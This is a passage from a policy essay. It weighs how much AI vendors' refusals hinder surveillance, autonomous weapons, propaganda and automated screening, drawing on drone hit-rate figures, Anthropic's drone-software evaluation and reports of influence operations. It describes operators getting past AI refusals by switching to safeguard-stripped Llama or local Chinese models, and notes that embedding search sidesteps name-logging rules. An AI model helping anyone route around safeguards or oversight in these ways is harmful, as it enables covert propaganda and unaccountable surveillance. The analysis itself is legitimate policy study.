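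In the United States, the government can buy much of this data. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to make a telephone company hand over a week of someone's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same reasoning to location data that police had obtained from Google, which covered only two hours, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Both cases were about compelling a company to produce records. As Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) explains, neither decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker, and the courts still haven't squarely settled that.

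Federal agencies take the position that they don't need a warrant to buy commercial data. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The Pentagon buys commercial data as well. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Nobody outside the government knows the full extent of the purchases. In November, Sherman called for Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys and how it uses the data (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026).

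Congress has tried to restrict the purchases themselves. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

A law like that could hinder a surveillance programme for longer than a model vendor can. An agency that has downloaded a model's weights can use them for years, but it can't use last spring's location records to find out who attended yesterday's protest. It has to keep buying data, so a ban on purchases would affect the programme within weeks. A single broker's refusal to sell would do much less, because others sell similar data.

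### Collecting foreign intelligence

American agencies also hold communications that they collected rather than bought. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) target foreigners abroad and keep the messages that Americans exchange with them. The NSA had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The FBI has searched databases containing this material millions of times for information about Americans, and the court that supervises the programme found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules.

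Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continues under existing court orders that allow it until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Supporters want to renew the law before Democrats take control of Congress in January, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that if Congress waits, it will pass "a very different 702." Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement. Renewal was still undecided in late November.

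Executive Order 12333 allows even broader collection overseas, with no court supervision and sometimes no specific target. Under one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile telephone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No agency could have had people listen to all of those calls. Here the government already has the data, and language models remove the limit set by the labour of going through it.

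Language models also weaken rules that Congress and the agencies wrote for older software. An analyst who searches Section 702 data for an American normally has to type a name or another identifier, which the system records. A language model can answer a question about who is organising a protest without anyone typing a name. Agencies hide Americans' names in intelligence reports, but a model may be able to identify them from the details. Just Security raises these concerns about language models in general, and a vendor's refusal would do little to address most of them. An embedding search is enough to get around the name rule, and it needs only a small open model.

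How much a red line adds also depends on what the law already forbids. The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that contracts needed no further restriction because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the government doesn't count its commercial purchases or its foreign-intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, disagreed and blamed the dispute on "personalities and politics." A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties but gives no details. A red line that forbids only illegal surveillance therefore adds little, while one that covers the analysis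 of purchased data forbids something American law currently allows.

### Which tasks a refusal affects

The table covers the case where every frontier vendor refuses. Its middle column lists the weakest model that the available evidence supports for each task, though weaker ones may also work.

| Task | What the agency needs | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Legal power, money or access to networks | None, unless the agency needs help to write new collection tools |
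| Transcribing, translating, sorting and searching | A small open model | A short delay, longer for languages with little training data |
| Linking accounts when clues are plentiful | A large open model | Higher costs |
| Linking the accounts of people who hide well | A frontier model | Missed people, until open models catch up |
| Locating photographs | A large open model for many, a frontier model for more | Fewer people found |
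| Building the system | A strong coding model or skilled programmers | Slower work, but no effect on a finished system |

A refusal therefore probably protects exiles more than people at home. A government can compel its own telephone companies and banks to hand over records, and modest software is enough to find most of its citizens in those records. It usually can't compel a foreign social network. To identify a critic who writes under a false name from abroad, it has to piece together sparse clues, and frontier models are still better at this. These searches also involve few enough people that even a poor agency could pay for the best model. The Chinese and Iranian operations that Anthropic found were mostly of this kind.

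An American agency is in a different position because not all of its vendors have refused. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. If Anthropic alone refuses to help the agency analyse purchased location data, the agency can use another frontier model for even the hardest tasks in the table.

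## Applying the test to autonomous weapons

Anthropic's other red line rules out fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An AI model could contribute to such a weapon by running on board and guiding it, by choosing targets or helping people choose them, or by writing the software that the weapon runs. These jobs need very different models, so the objection that a small model is good enough may be right about only some of them.

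### Guiding the weapon from on board

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak (2026) argued that the weapons clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract forbids something that was never likely to happen. He wrote that a general-purpose frontier model is "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon, and that the main attraction of autonomous drones is that they can evade jamming, which requires a model on the drone itself. A model in a data centre can't help a drone that has lost its radio link. Barak works at OpenAI, but he was giving his own opinion, and his argument doesn't flatter the company because it plays down a safeguard that OpenAI had advertised.

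The drones Ukraine has fielded mostly support his view. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone used by dozens of military units and made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flies the drone and selects a target, and an onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this AI is "very different" from the kind in the data centres that power Claude. Kateryna Bondar's study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian companies train small models to run on cheap chips, often starting from open-source vision software.

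Small models also did well where jamming was not the problem. Bondar reports that a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, which analyses drone footage on its own platform, got much better accuracy from several specialised models than from a single comprehensive one. Her study dates from March 2025, and frontier models have since become much better at reading images, but the finding suggests that lost connections are not the only reason for the "poor fit" Barak describes.

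His argument needs two corrections. Jamming doesn't always make AI on the drone necessary, because both armies also use drones connected to a human pilot by fibre-optic cable. More importantly, the drone doesn't have to be the part of the system that chooses targets. A frontier model in a data centre could choose them instead of a person, and drones running tiny models could then fly to them without a communications link. An army is much more likely to build that system than to run a frontier model such as Claude on the drone itself.

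### How often the drones hit

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army uses almost seven drones for each success, and at 75% it uses 1.3. Her figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. The forces also relied on the drone arriving within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Breaking Defense (2025) takes the same numbers from her study, so it doesn't confirm them.

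DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's equipment. Azhnyuk, the equipment's maker, told UNITED24 Media's Litnarovych that the system made strikes two to four times as effective. From 20%, that would mean a hit rate of 40% to 80%, so the brigade's result is at the top of his range.

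Other reports from 2025 were much less favourable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets. In footage from early 2024, a Russian drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then hit a pile of debris. DW cites press reports that the HX-2, an AI drone from the billion-dollar German company Helsing, had a low hit rate in 2025 tests.

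The technology has spread quickly since then. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. In July 2026, Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the technology had been in large-scale use on short-range drones since 2025 and on longer-range ones since 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep up. This doesn't prove the 80% figure, but an army at war is unlikely to keep buying equipment that doesn't help.

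These hit rates measure how well a drone reaches a target that a person has chosen. There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. Stepanenko describes a Russian drone, launched 30 to 50 times a day in May 2025, that reportedly selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. If the report is accurate, an onboard computer was already good enough for an army that would accept its mistakes. As in surveillance, the capability threshold depends on who is harmed by those mistakes. Telling a tank from an empty field is fairly easy, but an army that cared about civilians would need far better performance in a town full of buses and ambulances.

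The objection is largely right about onboard guidance. A frontier vendor's refusal would hardly have slowed Ukraine's companies.

### What Claude did in the Maven Smart System

Barak thought it more plausible that OpenAI's models would eventually help people select targets, as Claude was reportedly doing in Iran. Claude did this inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a user can compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026.

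Reports disagree about Claude's part in this. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude suggested hundreds of targets and provided precise coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped coordinate Maven's other models and made the system easier to operate. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could fire.

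The accounts may differ less than they seem. If an officer asks Claude for likely missile sites and it lists the ones the vision models have marked, one witness could say that Claude suggested the targets and another that it only looked them up. The Washington Post's report, which The News (2026) reprinted, credits the ranking of targets to Maven as a whole. Without the military's logs, outsiders can't tell how much of the ranking Claude did.

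A weaker model would probably have been enough for most of this work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so Claude can't explain most of that saving. (Other language models may have played some part, since Palantir's software gave access to AI models before Claude arrived.)

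An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 hours would take five hours with computer vision and one hour with both. Losing every language model would add four hours to the job, and switching to a somewhat weaker one would add less. The official didn't explain how speed was measured, so this is only a rough guide.

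Frontier models are harder to replace for some of the work. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of detections over time. The closest task in AgentFloor is probably combining conflicting sources. The best small open model did this about as well as GPT-5, but neither did it well enough to trust. Newer frontier models may now be better at it than small open models, and nobody has published a comparison on real intelligence work.

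The Pentagon's choice of Claude is also weak evidence of how much capability Maven needed. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, and for a long time Claude was the only frontier model publicly known to be on them. Replacing it was slow partly because any new model needs security approval, however good it is.

### Writing the weapon's software

A weapon that runs a tiny model still needs someone to write its software. Anthropic tested whether models could write it in the other half of its September 2026 evaluation. Each model wrote flight software for a simulated drone, saw the results of its test launches and revised the code. The table gives the share of launches that hit the target vehicle.

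| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier when the task was to drop a payload within five metres of a target. It succeeded in 83% of flights when the target stood still, while Opus 5 almost never missed. When the target moved, K3 succeeded in 53% of flights and Opus 5 in 76%. K3 ended more than 100 metres from its destination when the simulation jammed or falsified its satellite navigation.

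The samples are small. Each figure in the first two columns of results covers 60 launches, in five sets of twelve. Launches in the same set share much of their code, so a lucky design early in one set could produce several hits. Opus 5's lead over K3 on the parked vehicle, roughly 48 hits to 9, is probably too large to be luck, but K3's lead over Sonnet 5, 9 to 3, could easily be luck.

A simulation also leaves out much of what makes real weapons fail. Anthropic calls the results a floor because the models worked without the internet or human help. Help would probably narrow the gap, since Anthropic judged that a human partner could fix most of the mistakes holding back the weaker models. The company has an interest in showing that closed models lead, but also in showing that open models are close behind, because that supports its call for action on open weights. It didn't test any small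 models on these tasks or measure how much a model speeds up a human team.

A refusal to write this software matters most to a buyer without engineers. An army can hire engineers or, in Ukraine's case, buy a finished module from a company like The Fourth Law. A small armed group may have neither option, and an open model that hits a parked car in 15% of launches is a poor replacement for Opus 5. But building a weapon also takes materials and manufacturing equipment, which Anthropic expects to remain an important constraint for now.

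### Whether frontier models are reliable enough

Anthropic based this red line on the limits of current technology, not on a claim that autonomous weapons are always wrong. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He added that such weapons can't exercise the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. But he called partially autonomous weapons like Ukraine's "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

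This seems right as a description of Claude in February 2026. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, had reason to side with the Pentagon, but he called Anthropic's red lines reasonable and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings," according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Refuses to Bend to Pentagon on AI Safeguards*. Anthropic's drone evaluation adds little here because the models wrote software and did not control the weapon themselves, and a model that is good at the first task may be bad at the second.

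Amodei gave no figure for how reliable a model would have to be. Even one that identified 99% of targets correctly would get ten wrong in a day of 1,000 strikes. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often people misidentify targets, which they also do. An American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Defense One, a preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One argues that reliability is too narrow a test because Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could check them. The criticism is fair, since a model that read the outdated record perfectly would still have marked the school as a target.

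A refusal based on reliability should also lapse once models improve. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about Amodei's statement, a commenter called quinn (2026) noted that Anthropic's line against surveillance rests on political conviction, while its line against autonomous weapons treats the use as "not wrong but early." Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. That work might have helped remove Anthropic's own reason for refusing, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted the offer.

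### Judging a safety refusal by its effects

Whether Claude is fit to run a weapon depends on Claude, so the existence of a substitute can't prove Anthropic's argument wrong. Similarly, a company that makes car tyres can justifiably refuse to sell them for use on aircraft if they are unsafe at that speed, even if the airline can buy tyres from a rival and fly anyway.

The effects of a refusal still matter if the vendor's aim is to protect soldiers and civilians. Even if the vendor is right that its model is unsafe, withdrawing it could make things worse if the army switches to a less accurate one. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes with a model that misidentifies 3% of targets, and after the vendor refuses, it switches to a model that misidentifies 6%. If it still carries out all 1,000 strikes, wrongful strikes rise from 30 to 60. The refusal reduces wrongful strikes only if the army carries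 out fewer than 500 strikes.

A refusal can also make the weapon safer, even if the programme goes ahead. A small vision model trained to recognise armoured vehicles may well make fewer mistakes at that job than a general model. If so, and if the army would switch to the small model, then having a cheap, adequate substitute is a reason to refuse, though critics usually cite it as a reason not to bother. If the army switches to another frontier model instead, the error rate may hardly change.

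The Pentagon's stated position suggests that Anthropic's refusal had little immediate effect. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic refused a use that the Pentagon didn't want, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide whether to allow it if the Pentagon changed its mind.

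### What the red line covers

The red line forbids running Claude on board a drone, a use for which it was never a serious candidate. Whether it also forbids using Claude to write the drone's software is unclear. Amodei objected to a model that would "power" the weapon, which doesn't obviously include one that helps engineers write its code. The restriction on ordinary customers is wider, since Anthropic's usage policy forbids weapons design altogether and the company has added classifiers to block such requests.

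As the military describes it, Maven doesn't cross the line either. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and Amodei's statement lists operational planning among Claude's existing uses at the department. The Pentagon would cross it by letting Claude choose targets and order strikes without human approval. Claude would need new connections to do that, but Maven users can already go from a marked target to a strike order on one screen, so removing the person would be a much smaller step than building a new weapon.

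How much the line protects anyone therefore depends on what counts as a human decision. If 20 people had split the first day's 1,000 targets and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. Officers had probably studied many of those targets before the war. For a target first identified that morning, 14 minutes might be enough to confirm that a building was where Maven showed it, but not to find out that it had become a school.

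## Applying the test to mass persuasion and automated screening of people

Propagandists need text that passes for news, and benefits offices need to choose which claims to investigate. Organisations did both jobs in bulk before they had language models, so we can compare the models with what they replaced. Much of the harm in both cases depends on things other than the model's ability.

### CopyCop's move from OpenAI to Llama

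CopyCop is a covert Russian network of fake news sites, many of which pose as local American or French outlets. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 sites that the network had set up that year by September. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers and propagandists, concluded that CopyCop very likely runs its own models and is probably using one of two modified versions of Meta's small Llama-3-8B model, both with their safeguards removed.

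The evidence for self-hosting is strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, told French media that he didn't rely on commercial models and showed them a script for running local ones. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, Russian military intelligence (the GRU) helped pay for a server to run the AI tools and for the rent on the apartment that housed it. The exact model is less certain, because Recorded Future inferred it from Dougan's mention of a modified Llama, a date that a model had included in a published article, and the popularity of the two versions.

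Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* describes CopyCop's close ties to DC Weekly, an older site of Dougan's. Until September 2023, DC Weekly mostly copied articles from partisan sites and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Then it began using a model to rewrite them, and one article carried a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of topics, though the researchers couldn't rule out that other changes at the site contributed to the increase. The model could add the operators' preferred slant to a mainstream article, so they no longer had to find articles that already had it. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the copied ones.

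The move to self-hosting seems to have followed a restriction. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that some of the GRU's payments came after Dougan's sites began having trouble using Western AI systems. The Treasury says Dougan's partners in Moscow built the server to avoid foreign web hosts that would block them. Dougan also disliked the slant of Western models. In January 2025 he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news," and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train on. The server was already running by then, so Llama evidently hadn't satisfied him either.

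Nobody has measured the effect of this second switch as carefully as Wack and colleagues measured the effect of the first. CopyCop's network had at least 100 sites around the 2024 election and added more than 300 in 2025, but many of the new sites have hardly any audience. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's invented stories or been mentioned on social media.

Output quality may have fallen. Some articles included the model's notes, such as one describing the tone as "objective and factual," and the operators struggled to get correctly formatted output. Recorded Future suspects removing the safeguards made the models worse at following instructions. But DC Weekly published the same kind of notes when it used GPT-3, including one explaining that the article favoured Republicans, so the notes don't show that Llama was worse.

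CopyCop attracts its audience mainly through work that Llama doesn't do. The stories that spread rely on forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers. Dougan and his partners probably prepare these stories, and pro-Russian influencers then share them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one invented DC Weekly story about yachts that President Zelensky had supposedly bought. The rewritten news mostly serves to make the sites look real, and a small model is good enough for that because few people read it closely.

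The price of the model hardly matters here. DC Weekly published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023. Assuming 1,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per article, rewriting them at the 2026 prices given earlier would cost about $1.60 with a hosted Llama 3.1 8B, $15 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1,500 with GPT-6 Astra. Labour used to be the main expense. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

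### Why other propagandists still used Claude and ChatGPT

Many propagandists still use American vendors, which is puzzling if a small open model can do this work. Anthropic described nine influence operations on Claude in September 2026, and OpenAI reported several on ChatGPT the same year. These cases show what propagandists who still used a frontier vendor were getting from it, but not how many others have switched away, because vendors find only the operations that use their own models.

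The closest comparison with CopyCop is LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM asked for each article in JSON, a machine-readable format, with an exact length and three or four internal links, so that it could publish the articles automatically. CopyCop's operators had trouble getting JSON from their models, so Claude probably saved LKM some engineering. But LKM still didn't reach many readers. Anthropic put its campaign in category two on a six-category scale of reach, while Recorded Future found that CopyCop's stories routinely reach three or four. The formatting advantage is probably shrinking, because newer small models follow instructions better and software can force a model's output into a fixed format.

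Most of the operations used Claude for more than writing articles. A technology company in Istanbul had it write software to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Iranian state bodies had it write campaign plans and manuals that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used it to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the president and to Russia. As with Mali's interception platform, Claude's help with building an operation may be harder to replace than its help with running it.

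Operators may also choose frontier models for their better language skills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. An article on the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition," using the Russian word for traffic light. A better translator would have avoided that mistake. But 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site were copied from elsewhere, which doesn't require a model.

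The Chinese cases are the hardest to explain, because China has strong open-weight models of its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the plan's six elements kept. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the campaign had likely gone ahead with Chinese models running locally. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

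The campaign found almost no audience. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found from the campaign had four views, and none of its memes on the art site Pixiv had more than 108. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably hurt the campaign much more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

Even so, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found two more Chinese operations that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't say why they had chosen it over Chinese models. A private contractor for provincial governments probably ran one of them. Its staff also used ChatGPT to edit images, tidy spreadsheets and write code that automated logins, so they may just have found it convenient to use one tool for everything.

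A better model would probably do little for the reach of such posts. A user linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote both tweets, the number of followers probably explains most of the difference. A social media company that closes the larger account would therefore hurt this operation more than a vendor that withdraws its model.

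### Measuring replies to marketing emails

Commercial messages are easier to evaluate because the sender can count the replies. Bhola and colleagues, whose company runs a sales-outreach platform, compared frontier models from 2025 with small models they had trained on frontier models' drafts. The table gives results for an AI agent that researched each potential customer and sent them about four emails or LinkedIn messages. The small models are versions of Google's Gemma 3 with all parameters fine-tuned. The last column divides the cost by the response rate.

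| Model | Cost per person contacted | Response rate | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.2007 | 7.2% | $2.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.1106 | 6.9% | $1.60 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | $0.0071 | 6.5% | $0.11 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | $0.0035 | 6.1% | $0.06 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | $0.0012 | 5.3% | $0.02 |

The choice between Claude and the cheaper 12-billion-parameter model depends on how many people the seller can contact. Among 1,000 people, Claude would get 72 responses and the smaller model 65. Claude's seven extra responses would cost about $194, or $28 each. A firm selling an expensive product to a short list of possible customers would pay that. A spammer with millions of addresses would use the smaller model and write to more people.

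The gap in response rates may also be due to chance. The averages come from 2,000 people in ten campaigns. If each model wrote to that many, two equally good models could easily differ by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude led the 12-billion-parameter model by only 0.7. Claude's lead in the share of people who opened a message, 38.7% against 34.0%, is less likely to be due to chance. Bhola and colleagues report no margins of error, and their company has an interest in showing that cheap models work. Still, the results suggest that a refusal would hardly affect bulk advertising, even if some sellers lost a few replies.

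### Persuading someone in conversation

A stronger model might have more of an advantage in conversation than in an email written in advance, because in conversation it has to answer objections as a person raises them.

Beyond a fairly low level, model size seems to matter little for how persuasive a single message is. In a 2025 PNAS study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of different sizes write political messages. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The advantage of size mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic.

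Hackenburg also led a larger study of conversations, published in Science in December 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. Talking to a model changed people's opinions considerably more than reading a message from it did. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But training a model specifically to persuade could matter more than making it larger, and such training made Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This weakens the case that withholding frontier models will prevent mass persuasion. However, the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the model.

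Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five results for each family and grouped GPT-4o mini, a small model, with GPT-4.

Two of the operations disclosed in 2026 show where a frontier model might still help. In one, people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to learn his style and then chat with his contacts as if it were him. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know. A small model would probably make more mistakes in a long Persian conversation, and one odd answer to a friend could expose the impersonation.

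Scammers in Cambodia needed less from their model. They used a chatbot to pose as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service, then passed the victims to human operators, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. A small model could probably play the receptionist, because the scammers lose almost nothing if a victim notices something odd and leaves.

### Screening systems that predate language models

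Automated screening means using software to decide, or help staff decide, whose application or claim gets attention. Some of the most controversial systems contain no language model, so a company like Anthropic or OpenAI could not have stopped them by refusing to supply one.

| Use | System | What it does | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration tips | A Palantir service for the US immigration agency ICE | Summarises and translates tips from the public | Yes |
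| Benefits fraud | Rotterdam's risk model, used until 2021 | Scored welfare recipients on 315 attributes | No |
| Benefit debts | Australia's Robodebt scheme | Compared benefits with averaged yearly income | No |
| Health insurance | nH Predict, used by UnitedHealth | Predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital | No |
| Job applications | Workday's Candidate Skills Match | Compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement | Unclear |

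According to the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 list of its AI systems, ICE began using the tip service in May 2025. The service uses commercial language models that the agency hasn't trained on its own data. Summarising and translating short tips is similar to the message sorting discussed earlier, so a small open model could probably replace the commercial models after a short delay.

Vetting people's social media accounts can involve the much harder task of predicting what they will do. In 2017, ICE looked for software that could read visa holders' posts and predict who would commit crimes or contribute to society. It dropped the idea in 2018 because nothing on the market could do it, and planned to hire about 180 people to monitor posts instead. Language models can now do much of the reading, but nobody has shown that they can predict crimes from posts. If a vendor refuses to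 supply a model for both tasks, the agency loses a capable tool for reading posts and an unproven one for predicting crimes. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas.

The lawsuit over nH Predict, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off elderly patients' care. The plaintiffs put its error rate at 90% because patients win about that share of appeals, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 100,000 patients were refused care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win, leaving the error rate among the other 99,800 largely unknown. UnitedHealth says the tool guides planning and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The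 contract claims depend on whether clinical staff made the decisions, as the insurance documents promised, so a more accurate model would not resolve them.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants, partly because of age. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which applicants over 40 could ask to join. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020. If each application were 1,000 tokens long, reading them all would cost $110,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $11 million with GPT-6 Astra. Even with Astra, that is about a cent per application, so price would rarely stop an employer from using a frontier model.

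### What a better model would add

A language model could use evidence that older systems don't. nH Predict, for example, compares a patient with similar past patients, using facts such as age and diagnosis. A language model could also read a nurse's note that the patient fell twice yesterday. A small model can probably interpret one short note, but a long medical record with contradictory entries might require a stronger model.

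Language models can also explain their recommendations in plain words, which would help someone appeal. But a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, and an insurer could use a fluent explanation to make a poor decision look careful. The explanation is more useful if it quotes supporting passages from the patient's record, because the patient's doctor can check them.

The greatest benefit of using a frontier model would be fewer errors, but only if the errors come from the model. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were properly claiming benefits. The government used this method to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. A frontier model that followed the same rule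 would have made the same mistake.

### When a refusal makes screening worse

The vendors' policies allow much of this work if a person reviews it. UnitedHealth says its staff already make the final decisions, so a similar system built on Claude might meet that condition. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict predicted. A reviewer under such pressure adds very little protection, whichever model makes the prediction.

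If a vendor refuses to supply a screening system at all, a worse model may screen the same people instead. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. A frontier model finds 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. The model the office uses instead finds the same share of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, so the number of honest people under suspicion rises from 1,960 to 4,900.

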